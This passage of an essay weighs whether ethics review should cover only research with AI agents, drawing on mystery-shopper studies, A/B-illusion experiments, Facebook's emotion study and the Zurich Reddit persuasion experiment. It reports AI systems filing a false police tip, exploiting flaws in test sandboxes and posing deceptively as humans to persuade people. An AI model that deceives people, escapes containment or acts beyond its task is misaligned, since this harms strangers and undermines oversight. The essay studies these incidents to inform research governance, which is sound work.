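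The other conditions are easier to meet. The team needs email addresses to send the messages but can delete them before analysing the results. It would have to respect the recipients' legal rights, including any under anti-spam law, and return donations the agent obtained through false claims. It could then tell recipients what had happened, although a second email may annoy those who disliked the first.

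Committees already make this kind of decision about human callers. In mystery shopper studies, researchers pose as customers or patients because people may behave differently when they know somebody is watching. *Ethical considerations for mystery shopper studies of pharmaceutical sales* (Collins, Moles and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as a covert form of ethnographic research.

For *Availability of Oral Emergency Contraception in German Community Pharmacies*, students phoned pharmacies without saying the call was for a study. The ethics committee of a German university waived the consent requirement, and the pharmacies could not opt out. But the researchers had written to them about six months earlier to say that calls would come sometime between August and October 2021. The researchers made no audio recordings and stored the data anonymously. A team testing an AI caller could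 take the same steps.

*Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* sent actors posing as patients to health-care providers in Mumbai and Patna. Two committees waived the need for the providers' consent. They accepted that asking could lead providers to recognise the actors, and judged the risk to be no more than minimal.

In Britain, a committee approved unannounced calls to general practice receptionists for the *Receptionist rECognition and rEferral of PaTients with Stroke (RECEPTS) study*. The researchers limited themselves to ten calls per practice over three months, of at most two minutes each, so no practice would lose more than 20 minutes. *Secret shopper studies* recommends using a short script and not booking real appointments, because critics complain that such calls take time away from patients. It also says that many of these studies qualify for an exemption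 from the usual committee review in the United States.

These examples weaken the second reply. If lack of consent set research apart, the people contacted in reviewed research would normally have consented, but in these studies they hadn't. Instead, they got a limit on the number of calls, a warning or a second opinion on the risk, all of which a company could also provide.

### The A/B illusion

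Some critics think the feeling behind the second reply is a mistake. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer named it the A/B illusion in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). People object when an organisation randomly gives some of them policy A and others policy B to see which works better, although they would accept either policy if the organisation imposed it on everyone.

Meyer's *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* describes a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. The executive could send the letter to everyone, or to no one, without asking permission. Sending it to a random half would show whether it works. Meyer argues that this experiment shouldn't cause outrage, because nobody gets a letter that the company couldn't have sent without it. Facebook's study of emotions, which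 had prompted some of Meyer's earlier work, did cause outrage.

If Meyer is right, some supporters of research-only review may be under the same illusion. They see a company's untested agent as an ordinary product and a university's test of the same agent as an experiment on the public, though the person who answers the phone is no more certain to benefit from the product than from the test.

### Do people really dislike experiments?

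*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Most were Americans recruited online, and some were health-care workers. Each read a short story about a decision and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In one group's story, the decision was to use policy A for everyone. In another's, it was to use policy B for everyone, and in a third's, it was to run an experiment comparing the two.

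In the first story, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent infections. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges got an average rating of 3.93, and putting them on posters got 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other got 2.74. That was 0.94 standard deviations below the badges and 1.32 below the posters, which are large gaps for a study of this kind.

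The effect was usually smaller outside hospitals. It averaged 0.44 standard deviations across stories about genetic testing, self-driving cars, retirement plans, recruiting health workers, poverty and teachers' well-being. There was no clear effect in a seventh story, about a basic income. In a story about a doctor choosing between two approved blood pressure drugs, the effect was 0.96. It was 0.64 in a version where patients at a walk-in clinic would get one drug or the other by chance anyway, and 0.15 when the team repeated that version with people recruited through a different service. Among health-care workers, the effect was 0.86 in the hospital story and 0.87 in the drug story.

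The stories never mentioned consent. In the four studies where the team analysed participants' explanations, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made the same complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by the policy either. This result bears most directly on the second reply, since it suggests that people notice missing consent mainly when somebody calls the activity an experiment. But most participants didn't mention consent, and Meyer and colleagues found that no single explanation accounted for the effect.

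*Critical condition* (2020), by Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, reaches the opposite conclusion, that people dislike an experiment no more than the worst policy it tests. In its six studies of experiments by companies, when people accepted every policy in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they found the experiment unacceptable too, but less so than the policy.

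The disagreement is partly about arithmetic. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, imagine offering people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30% of people, but an experiment that could give people either one is a problem for 60%, even though nobody in the example dislikes experiments.

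The same thing could have happened in the 2019 studies, because each person rated only one option. In the retirement story, 19.4% objected to each policy and 36.8% to the experiment. If no one objected to both policies, 38.8% would have objected to at least one, which is enough to explain the objections to the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how much the two groups of objectors overlapped by asking 99 new people to rate both policies. They then reanalysed seven of the nine kinds of story and found that the experiments scored 3.48 on average, about the same as people's less favoured policy, at 3.44.

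They objected to the other two stories for a different reason. In the hospital story, only the director who runs the experiment is shown knowing about both safety measures and withholding one from each patient. In the drug story, only the doctor who runs the experiment seems unsure what to prescribe, and readers might think he is running an illegal trial without oversight. If so, some readers may have been objecting to the lack of an ethics committee.

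Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate all three options in one of five stories, which let them compare the experiment with each person's own less favoured policy. The experiment scored lower in four of the stories and higher in the one about self-driving cars. In the retirement story, the experiment scored 3.36 and the less favoured policy 3.77, so the dessert problem can't explain the whole effect.

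People were also more divided than the averages suggest. Across the five stories, 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, but 37% ranked it as the best. In the walk-in clinic story, 59% ranked it best. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. This is the clearest sign of the illusion, though most people didn't show it in that form.

Later work hasn't settled how general the effect is. In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) reported work with Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis that repeated one of the original studies and tried six variations. The repetition found the effect, but the team concluded from the variations that it was neither robust nor general. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the variations changed too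 many things at once, such as asking people to judge several hospitals instead of one doctor and to answer six questions instead of one. Answers to some of the six questions still showed the effect.

These experiments seem to show that a substantial minority of people sometimes dislike an experiment more than any of the treatments it compares, and that the wording and setting make a big difference. None of them covered AI agents that contact strangers.

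### What these reactions say about review

The studies give a reason to doubt the argument that only research needs review because being experimented on without consent feels worse. If the same people don't notice the missing consent when a company imposes an untested policy, their feeling is poor evidence that consent separates the two cases. But they could resolve the inconsistency by demanding consent in both cases or in neither, and the experiments can't show which is right.

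Public reactions can matter even when they are mistaken, because a harmless study can still reduce public trust in science. Under Wertheimer's approach, that could be a second-order reason for review. It would also be a reason to explain such studies better, which might be less burdensome than review.

The patients and employees in the stories will get policy A or policy B whether or not anyone runs an experiment, so the experiment only changes who gets which. This is not true of most agent research. If a university doesn't run its study, the 300 strangers get no email. Meyer accordingly limits the argument to low-risk tests on people who stand to benefit from the results, and excludes "transient passers-by" who have no continuing relationship with the company.

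The A/B illusion is therefore most relevant when the contacts would happen anyway. If a company's agent is going to call 10,000 restaurants for its customers next month, using a shorter greeting in half the calls adds almost no burden and may show how to save the restaurants' staff time.

Meyer still wants review when experimenters don't ask people whether they accept a risk. Someone less invested in the study should check that the risk is minimal and worth taking, and Meyer applies this to academics, journalists, company data scientists and amateurs alike. By that standard, the hobbyist who called MJ Rathbun a social experiment needed this check as much as a university would have.

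## Can reviewing only research do more harm than good?

Some critics of research-only review think it can leave the public worse off. Useful studies may start late, never start, move somewhere without a committee or go unpublished, while companies and hobbyists keep running the same agents.

### How a review could leave people worse off

Suppose a university team wants to measure how often a popular shopping agent sends sellers false complaints. If approval takes three months and the company replaces the agent after two, the team ends up testing an agent that customers no longer use. Meanwhile, sellers receive false complaints that the company might have prevented if it had been warned earlier. The delay would matter much less for a question whose answer changes slowly, such as whether sellers mind hearing from agents at all.

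The committee could also refuse the study, or attach so many conditions that the team gives up. That spares sellers any harm the study would have caused, so it counts against review only if the findings would have been worth more than avoiding that harm. Committees have some reason to err towards refusal, because a seller harmed by an approved study can complain, while nobody can identify the sellers a refused study would have helped.

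Displacement happens when an activity moves from a setting with review to one without it. The team could ask a company to run the agents and share the records, or a student could install OpenClaw at home and call it a hobby. Neither would normally need a committee's approval. But displacement isn't always bad. If the team moves the study into a sealed copy of a shopping site, no seller gets a false complaint.

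Finally, researchers who skipped review might not publish, for fear that a journal would ask about it. This fear is probably weak now. The August 2026 study of permission policies came out without any review, and McKee's figures suggest that many conference papers don't mention review. Companies have less reason to publish, so the public may learn nothing from a study that moves to one, even if it goes well.

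### Facebook's emotion study

In January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw for a week. Its software classed a friend's post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. It hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For two comparison groups, the software hid posts at random.

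Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These changes are tiny for any one person. People were angry mostly because Facebook had tried to change users' emotions without telling them.

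Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two had done the work at Cornell University, which has an ethics committee. Mollen recounts that the Cornell researchers applied to it. The committee judged review unnecessary because Facebook had collected the data independently before they became involved, so they were essentially working with existing data. The published paper credits all three with designing the research, which makes this harder to accept.

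Mollen uses the case to show how researchers could avoid review on purpose. A university team that doubts it would get approval could let a company collect the data, then analyse the existing records, which may not need review. Mollen calls this research ethics regulatory arbitrage, meaning arranging work to exploit a gap between two sets of rules. It is easy to do because universities, companies and public bodies already work together on so much research into new technology. Mollen doesn't suggest that the Cornell researchers intended to avoid review.

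The route would work just as well for agents. A company could have an agent email 300 strangers and then give the replies to a university, whose review committee might see only a file of text.

But the Facebook study shows only that this route exists, not that many people take it. Facebook doesn't seem to have run the experiment to get around a committee at Cornell, and it was running plenty of other tests on its users without academics. The study better supports the worry about publication. The public heard about this test because the researchers published it in a scientific journal, and the reaction gave other companies a reason to keep theirs quiet. That July, Michelle Meyer and several co-authors warned in *Nature* that such reactions would drive social trials underground.

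Raising the demands on companies, as Mollen prefers, would stop researchers from avoiding review by working through Facebook. Exempting Cornell from review would also remove the reason to do so, but it would give Facebook's users no more protection than they had in 2012.

### The Michigan checklist

The other precedent comes from intensive care, where doctors often put a tube called a central line into a large vein. Bacteria can enter the blood along the line and cause a dangerous infection. In 2004, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues began working with intensive-care units in Michigan to prevent these infections. Doctors were to wash their hands, wear sterile clothing, cover the patient with a sterile drape, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove lines a patient no longer needed. Staff used a checklist to make sure these steps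 were followed.

Pronovost and colleagues published the results from 103 units in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006. Before the project, the units averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day). After 16 to 18 months, the average had fallen 82%, to 1.4. The median unit went from 2.7 to zero within three months. The project had no comparison group of units without the checklist, so we can't tell exactly how much of the improvement it caused.

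Johns Hopkins' ethics committee had decided that the project was exempt from review. After a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the Common Rule for HHS, disagreed. It told the university in 2007 that the project was human-subjects research that a committee should have reviewed, and that the researchers had needed consent or a waiver. That December, the surgeon Atul Gawande wrote in the *New York Times* that the office had shut the programme down, and that Johns Hopkins had also stopped its plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island.

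The office ended the dispute in February 2008. It said Michigan's hospitals could keep using the checklist because they were now using it only to improve care, not for research. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for a quick form of review and a waiver of consent.

As in Smithells's example, the hospital could use the checklist on every patient without review, but needed a committee's approval to study whether it worked. Under the proposed rule, a university might likewise need approval to test whether making an agent ask permission before emailing strangers reduces unwanted emails, while a company could add that precaution without review.

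The case is weaker evidence against committees than Gawande suggested. No committee delayed the original study, because Johns Hopkins had let it go ahead without review. A regulator and the university later disagreed about what the rule required, and that disagreement caused the disruption. A clearer rule could have prevented this. The dispute also doesn't show how many infections the interruption caused, if any.

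Most agent studies also differ from Pronovost's checklist study. His patients stood to benefit from precautions that doctors already thought were sound. A study that sends agents to strangers to see what goes wrong offers those strangers no benefit. The precedent mainly supports lenient review for studies that add a precaution to something people are already doing.

### What researchers can learn only among real people

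A committee that kept agents off the live internet could do damage, because researchers can't learn everything they need from sealed tests. Mollen (2025) explains why in *LLMs beyond the lab*, beginning with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models.

A benchmark may test only the abilities its designers already know about. Its results may not hold in a more complicated setting, and it may not measure what it is named for, especially if that is something like "fairness" or "safety". It also can't measure effects on society, such as lost jobs, by examining the model alone. All of these problems apply to agents. For example, researchers can count an agent's false claims in a sealed copy of an email system, but they can't find out there whether a charity would believe those claims or how Rob Pike would feel about being thanked.

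Forecasts don't supply the missing information either. Mollen discusses the Delphi method, in which experts try to reach a consensus about what a technology will do. But people use these systems in such complicated settings that confident predictions are difficult, and forecasters may spend too much time on dramatic scenarios and too little on likely ones. There is also the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by the time a technology's effects are clear, the technology is much harder to change.

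Mollen thinks large language models make all this worse, because their inner workings are hard to see and they may develop abilities that smaller versions didn't have. Researchers dispute whether those abilities appear suddenly, but Mollen's point doesn't depend on the answer, since it is hard to know everything a model can do either way.

Studies in real settings can show how a system performs where people will use it, and whether it does better than another system or a person. They can also help an organisation work out what rules its staff need, and detect social effects as they emerge. Mollen's examples include New York City's schools, which tested language models for lesson planning, and a 2023 comparison of phishing emails on 112 Harvard students, in which emails written by people did far better than those written by AI. Models have improved so much that the phishing result may no longer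 hold. Findings like this go out of date quickly, which makes a long wait for approval more harmful.

Most of these examples, though, took place inside organisations that had chosen to try the technology. Real-world tests can use people who have agreed to take part. A team could learn a lot about a shopping agent by recruiting 50 shop owners who agree to hear from it at some point over two months. The owners would know that an agent might write, but not when or about what. Researchers need to involve strangers mainly when a warning would change the behaviour they want to observe.

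Mollen doesn't offer any of this as a reason to drop ethical oversight. In the same paper, Mollen describes harms from real-world studies and worries that knowledge about AI is increasingly privately held. That worry also supports the critics, because if review made university studies rarer and left company tests alone, companies would hold an even larger share of that knowledge.

### Anthropic takes its tests offline

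Anthropic is currently restricting its tests more than its products. On 9 October 2026, after incidents that included the false tip to the Philadelphia police, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already done so for some of the riskiest cybersecurity tests. According to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Vázquez, 2026), the suspension will last until the company has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring can stop this kind of behaviour.

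The suspension shows what happens when tests face a restriction that ordinary use doesn't, though it can't show what ethics committees do, since none ordered it. It covers internal evaluations, and there is no sign that customers lost the same access. Developers have been able to let Claude fetch web pages since September 2025, when Anthropic added a tool for this to its developer interface (Willison, *Claude API*, 2025). The suspension also doesn't seem to cover Anthropic's staff when they use Claude for their own work, although some of the unwanted actions happened during that work.

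Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it has restored access, but it did end an earlier pause. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had restarted outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, with strict new safeguards, about a month after stopping them. That pause came before the October suspension and applied to different tests, but it suggests that a pause of this kind can be short, in which case the company loses time rather than a whole line of research.

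How much Anthropic loses depends on what it can reproduce offline. It could easily build a copy of a police tip form, and Claude Haiku 4.5 might well have filled that in too, but somebody would have had to think of building one. Haiku came across the real form because the exercise used randomly chosen pages, which is how testers find problems they weren't looking for.

In the statement that Vázquez quotes, Anthropic also said that many of the unwanted actions occurred when Claude's task was ambiguous or impossible. Customers often set such tasks, for example by asking for a hotel room in Lyon under €120 on a night when there aren't any. If the company can't observe how its agents react to these tasks on real websites before release, the owners of those websites may find out before the company does.

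Taking a test offline doesn't remove all the risk either. In August, Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests and found that models had exploited various mistakes in how staff had sealed off the test environments. None of these led to a break-in outside. Anthropic had also built the classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, so it had a less drastic option than cutting off access. It cut off access anyway, which suggests that it didn't yet trust the classifier enough.

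The suspension was probably reasonable. Anthropic had just learned that its tests were affecting strangers, and it couldn't be sure of preventing this. But the suspension makes the most sense if it is short, because the agents keep encountering strangers while the tests are offline.

### A break-even model

A simple model can show when review would do more harm than good. The numbers in it are illustrative, and all the quantities use the same unit, which could be euros. For an average study:

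- *h* is the expected harm to other people without review;
- *e* is the share of that harm that review prevents;
- *d* is the share of studies that review displaces;
- *k* is the harm a displaced study does, as a multiple of *h*;
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one study; and
- *v* is the value lost when a study is displaced, for example because nobody publishes it.

Without review, each study does harm *h*. With review, a share 1 − *d* of studies stay and do harm *h*(1 − *e*), while a share *d* move away and do harm *kh*. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the harm that review prevents, *h*[*e*(1 − *d*) − *d*(*k* − 1)]. Review also costs *c* for every study that stays and loses *v* for every study that leaves, so:

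net benefit = *h*[*e*(1 − *d*) − *d*(*k* − 1)] − *c*(1 − *d*) − *vd*

Suppose *h* = 100, *e* = 0.4, *c* = 5 and *v* = 20. The table compares the results if displaced studies do 50% more harm than before (*k* = 1.5) with the results if they do the same harm (*k* = 1).

| Share displaced (*d*) | Harm prevented, *k* = 1.5 | Net benefit, *k* = 1.5 | Harm prevented, *k* = 1 | Net benefit, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
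| 0 | 40 | +35 | 40 | +35 |
| 0.2 | 22 | +14 | 32 | +24 |
| 0.4 | 4 | −7 | 24 | +13 |
| 0.6 | −14 | −28 | 16 | +2 |

When displaced studies are more harmful, review is worthwhile only if it displaces less than one-third of studies, so it is worthwhile at one-fifth but not at two-fifths. At two-fifths, review still reduces harm slightly, by 4, but the burden of reviewing and the lost knowledge outweigh this reduction. Review increases total harm only if it displaces more than about 44% of studies.

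When *k* = 1, the term *d*(*k* − 1) disappears and the harm prevented is *he*(1 − *d*), which can't be negative. Displacement then makes the reduction in harm smaller but can't turn it into an increase, because a study that moves elsewhere causes the same harm it would have caused without review. Review could still be a bad idea overall if it were expensive or caused enough knowledge to be lost. But a critic who says that displacement makes strangers less safe has to show that people take less care where the studies go.

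In some cases *k* can be expected to exceed 1, because a student who runs an agent at home may have nobody to watch it overnight, and a company may switch off safeguards that a university would have had to keep. In other cases *k* is below 1. It is close to zero for a study that moves into a sealed copy of a website, and zero for a study that the team abandons, since that harms nobody. But an abandoned study loses all of its value, so *v* would be much larger than for a study that a company runs and learns from privately.

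The model leaves out the harm that a study's findings could prevent in products, unless *v* includes it. For a study of an agent with millions of users, that harm could be larger than any other number in the model. If *v* were 200 instead of 20, with *k* = 1, review would do more harm than good once it displaced about 15% of studies, although it would still reduce the harm that studies themselves cause.

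### Which of these has anyone measured?

Cost is the best-known drawback of review. Wilson and Hunter cite a British estimate of £1,650 per application, but it is not about agents and does not account for delays.

There is much less evidence on *e*, as Mollen acknowledges, although the whole case for committees depends on it. Committees may still prevent harm, but prevented harm can't be observed directly, and comparing reviewed studies with unreviewed ones would be misleading if committees get the riskier work.

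Whether *e* is 0.4 or 0.1 matters a great deal. With *k* = 1.5 and the other numbers in the table unchanged, a committee that prevented only a tenth of the harm would do more harm than good once it displaced about 7% of studies. Committees that have never dealt with agents might easily be that ineffective at first, since they may not know which scaffold settings stop an agent from sending email.

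There don't seem to be any measurements of *d* or *k* for agent studies. The Facebook study shows a way to avoid review, but not how many people use it. The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic show that company tests can go badly wrong, but those tests had not moved there from universities, and estimating *k* would require comparing the same study at a university and at a company. The expected harm *h* is also uncertain because incident rates depend heavily on which runs a company counts, and nobody can estimate a study's value with much confidence before its results are in.

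A university could find out some of this fairly easily. It could record every change its committee asks for and have independent experts judge whether each one would have prevented harm. It could ask researchers which studies they had dropped, moved or redesigned to avoid review. It could also assign comparable low-risk studies at random to a full committee or a single reviewer and compare the delays and complaints. People who dislike policy experiments may object to the random assignment, but researchers already go through review without anyone knowing how well it works.

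So critics haven't shown that reviewing only research would do more harm than good, and defenders can't show the opposite. The critics' argument is most convincing for low-risk studies of agents that people already use widely, where a committee has little harm to prevent and a delay may do harm itself. It is least convincing for tests with safeguards switched off, where review could prevent much more harm and a few weeks' wait matters little by comparison.

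### Would faster review solve the problem?

Defenders can reply that the critics' argument applies only to slow review. If most applications got an answer within a few days, researchers would spend less on them and have less reason to go elsewhere, so both *c* and *d* would fall. If *c* drops from 5 to 1 and *d* from 0.2 to 0.05, with *k* still at 1.5, the net benefit rises from 14 to about 34.

Fast review is realistic, at least for simple studies. The federal office thought the Michigan project would probably have qualified for quick review, and Oxford already sends low-risk applications to a small group. Teams could state on a form whether their agent can contact real people, spend money or publish text, and whether a person approves each action first. A team whose agent can do none of the first three things could start the same day.

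A quick review may also miss more problems. If *e* fell by half, to 0.2, the net benefit of the faster system would be only about 15, hardly better than that of the slow one. Fast review is therefore most useful where there are few problems to find. A team that wants to let an agent write to strangers unsupervised should still expect questions from reviewers.

The model also supports exempting some studies altogether. Even if review displaces nobody, it is justified only when *h* × *e* is greater than *c*. With *e* = 0.4 and *c* = 5, the expected harm must be above 12.5. A test like this would exempt the polite calls about a kettle, because reviewing them would cost far more than the staff time they took up.

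Researchers who want to avoid scrutiny altogether, or who expect a refusal, will prefer a company partner even if the committee answers in a day. A university could catch some of these cases by asking its researchers about data that a partner is collecting for them, as well as data they collect themselves. That question might have brought the Facebook study before Cornell's committee if someone had asked it before January 2012.

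## Do rules for research change how companies and hobbyists behave?

Another reply to the consistency objection is that researchers show other people what is acceptable. If universities require a person to read each message before an agent emails it to a stranger, companies may come to see that check as normal. Reviewing research could then protect people from agents that no committee examines.

If this is true, it answers the complaint that research-only review is futile. In the earlier example of a million unwanted emails a year, reviewing research prevented 5,000. If companies and hobbyists adopted the same precautions and stopped just 1% of the 990,000 emails that don't come from research, that would prevent another 9,900, almost twice as many as review prevents directly. So even a slight influence on companies and hobbyists could matter more than the direct effect of review. The evidence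 for such an influence is thin, though, and the best of it is 50 years old.

### How a research norm could spread

If review committees required agents to tell people they are AI systems, the rule could spread beyond research in several ways. Researchers trained under it could keep following it when they moved to companies. Journals and funders could require it of anyone who wanted to publish or get a grant, including company scientists. Companies could adopt it to win customers' trust. Legislators looking for a ready-made standard could write it into law.

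Each of these routes can fail. A new employee may not get a say in how the company runs its agents. A journal can't impose rules on a company that doesn't want to publish, and a company that adopts a precaution to win trust can drop it when it becomes expensive. Only a law would bind a hobbyist who has never worked in a laboratory and has no reputation to protect, and enforcing it would still require finding them.

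Journals don't seem to enforce ethics review much, even among academics. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) cites a 2021 study of research that used Reddit data, which found that only 13.9% of the papers mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Many of those studies used only public posts and may not have needed review, but journals that rarely ask academics about it seem unlikely to be changing what companies do.

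### The recombinant DNA guidelines

The best precedent is research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, for example by putting an animal gene into a bacterium. In the early 1970s, some of the biologists developing the technique worried that a modified bacterium might escape and make people ill. They called for a pause on the riskiest experiments, and a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California recommended precautions.

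In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the 1975 Asilomar conference's recommendations on recombinant DNA research into guidelines. The guidelines set a level of containment for each type of experiment, and a biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work.

The guidelines governed only NIH's own laboratories, its grantees and its contractors. In its announcement, NIH (1976) said it expected other laboratories in the United States and abroad to adopt them too. Federal agencies soon agreed, through a committee, to require compliance from the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

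It was harder to get companies to follow the guidelines. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* acknowledges that the government had no legal power to make a privately funded institution comply. The government instead offered to process patent applications faster if applicants certified that they had followed the guidelines, in whole or in part.

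Many companies sent details of their work to NIH and its advisory committee for approval, although nobody could make them. The guidelines still had a section on voluntary compliance 18 years after the first version (Federal Register, 1994). This is evidence that a rule for publicly funded researchers can change what companies do, but it doesn't show what share of companies complied, because a company that ignored the guidelines had no reason to tell NIH.

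It is also unclear why the others complied. Some had academic founders, such as Genentech co-founder Herbert Boyer, who helped invent the technique, and these founders may have kept following the guidelines out of habit. But Congress was also considering bills to extend the guidelines to industry, and voluntary compliance gave it less reason to pass one. If the threat of legislation was the main reason they complied, the precedent supports threatening companies with a law more than setting an example for them.

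Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a local law on recombinant DNA research, although Congress never passed a national one. In 1976, Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory alarmed the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, and the city council temporarily banned the riskier experiments. A review board of local residents spent months hearing from scientists, then recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The ordinance, passed in February 1977, required all recombinant DNA research in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for it, and gave a city committee a role in overseeing it. In 1981, as companies began to arrive, the council revised the ordinance to require permits.

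A Cambridge ordinance turned a condition on federal grants into law for everybody in the city, which is almost exactly what defenders of research-only review hope for. The ordinance doesn't seem to have driven companies away, since Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

AI agents differ from recombinant DNA in ways that make this harder to repeat. A biotechnology company in 1977 needed trained staff and a laboratory that a city could inspect. If something escaped, the company's employees would probably fall ill first, so it had a good reason to be careful. The hobbyist behind MJ Rathbun needed only a virtual machine and access to some models, and the person harmed was a stranger.

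The largest AI companies look much more like the early biotechnology industry. There are few of them, they need enormous data centres, and they hire many people from universities. So the precedent makes it plausible that research rules could influence OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is almost no evidence of how they would affect someone running OpenClaw at home.

Some research rules are also easier to copy than others. Containment protects a laboratory's neighbours whether a university or a company owns it. A company could easily adopt a rule that an agent must say what it is, or wait two seconds between requests to a website. It would have less use for a rule that a study must be able to answer its question, because a sales agent isn't doing research.

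### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

If researchers are to set an example, it has to be a good one. A recent Swiss study set a bad example even though it had been through an ethics committee.

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly ran AI accounts that joined in. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. One account claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, another to work at a domestic violence shelter, and a third to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

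For some comments, the researchers first had a second model guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, to tailor the argument to them. The researchers told that model not to worry about ethics or privacy and falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

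The team had applied to a University of Zurich ethics committee in April 2024. The application covered four studies of whether AI could reduce political polarisation, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

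The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and told participants nothing until the study was over. They could do this because the committee's opinions were only recommendations. Even so, they told the forum's moderators afterwards that the study had been approved, and gave an approval number. The moderators made all this public in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

The moderators also revealed that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee, although their application described arguments based on people's values. The Common Rule would have required them to get approval first.

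Responsibility for the study is disputed. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that none of its staff or students were involved while it ran. If so, the university no longer controlled a study that one of its committees had advised on.

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that the study couldn't have been done if the accounts had disclosed that they were AI. They also said that the risk was low and that the findings could help online communities defend themselves against malicious AI campaigns, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*. Their results partly support this argument. The AI accounts were three to six times as successful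 as humans at changing people's minds, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, and propagandists wouldn't seek a committee's approval before trying the same thing.

The researchers also said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, yet they let the agent pose as a rape survivor. Having a person approve an agent's messages is a common precaution, but it does little good if that person will approve almost anything.

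The moderators answered that OpenAI had recently studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone. This is a good objection, though an offline test can show how persuasive readers find an argument but not whether it would have changed the original poster's mind.

The researchers could also have asked the moderators first. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a moderator said the forum was very happy to help researchers, especially those who explain their plans beforehand. The moderators would have refused this study, but that was not a good reason to skip asking.

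Research won't necessarily set the example that companies ought to follow. OpenAI used a gentler method than the university researchers, even though the researchers had gone to a review committee. Willison drew a similar contrast with Meta, whose bots had once claimed in Facebook groups to have a child, but carried a label saying that they were AI. These two examples aren't enough to show that companies usually behave better than researchers.

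### What the Reddit study did to trust

Wilson and Hunter thought research needs special rules partly because it depends on public trust. The Reddit study made people angry. The moderators' post drew about 1,500 comments, and Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

But the comments came from people who cared enough to write one, and nobody seems to have measured how much the forum's users trusted scientists before and after. The moderators objected to researchers who manipulated people without asking, but kept offering to help those who asked.

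The damage to trust within the forum may be more serious. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still believe they were debating with humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Users would have the same doubt if the accounts belonged to a company testing a persuasive chatbot or a hobbyist doing it for fun.

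A committee's approval didn't reassure the people studied. People who feel used may not care that a committee they have never heard of approved the research. In another case, Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and colleagues retracted a paper after complaints from the Reddit community it concerned, although the paper said they had ethical approval.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guidance for applicants, allows a group application on condition that no later change turns a "no" on its checklist into a "yes", which the researchers have to check themselves.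 This condition may be older than the Reddit study, and it would catch a switch to personalised arguments only if the checklist included a question about them and the researchers answered it honestly.

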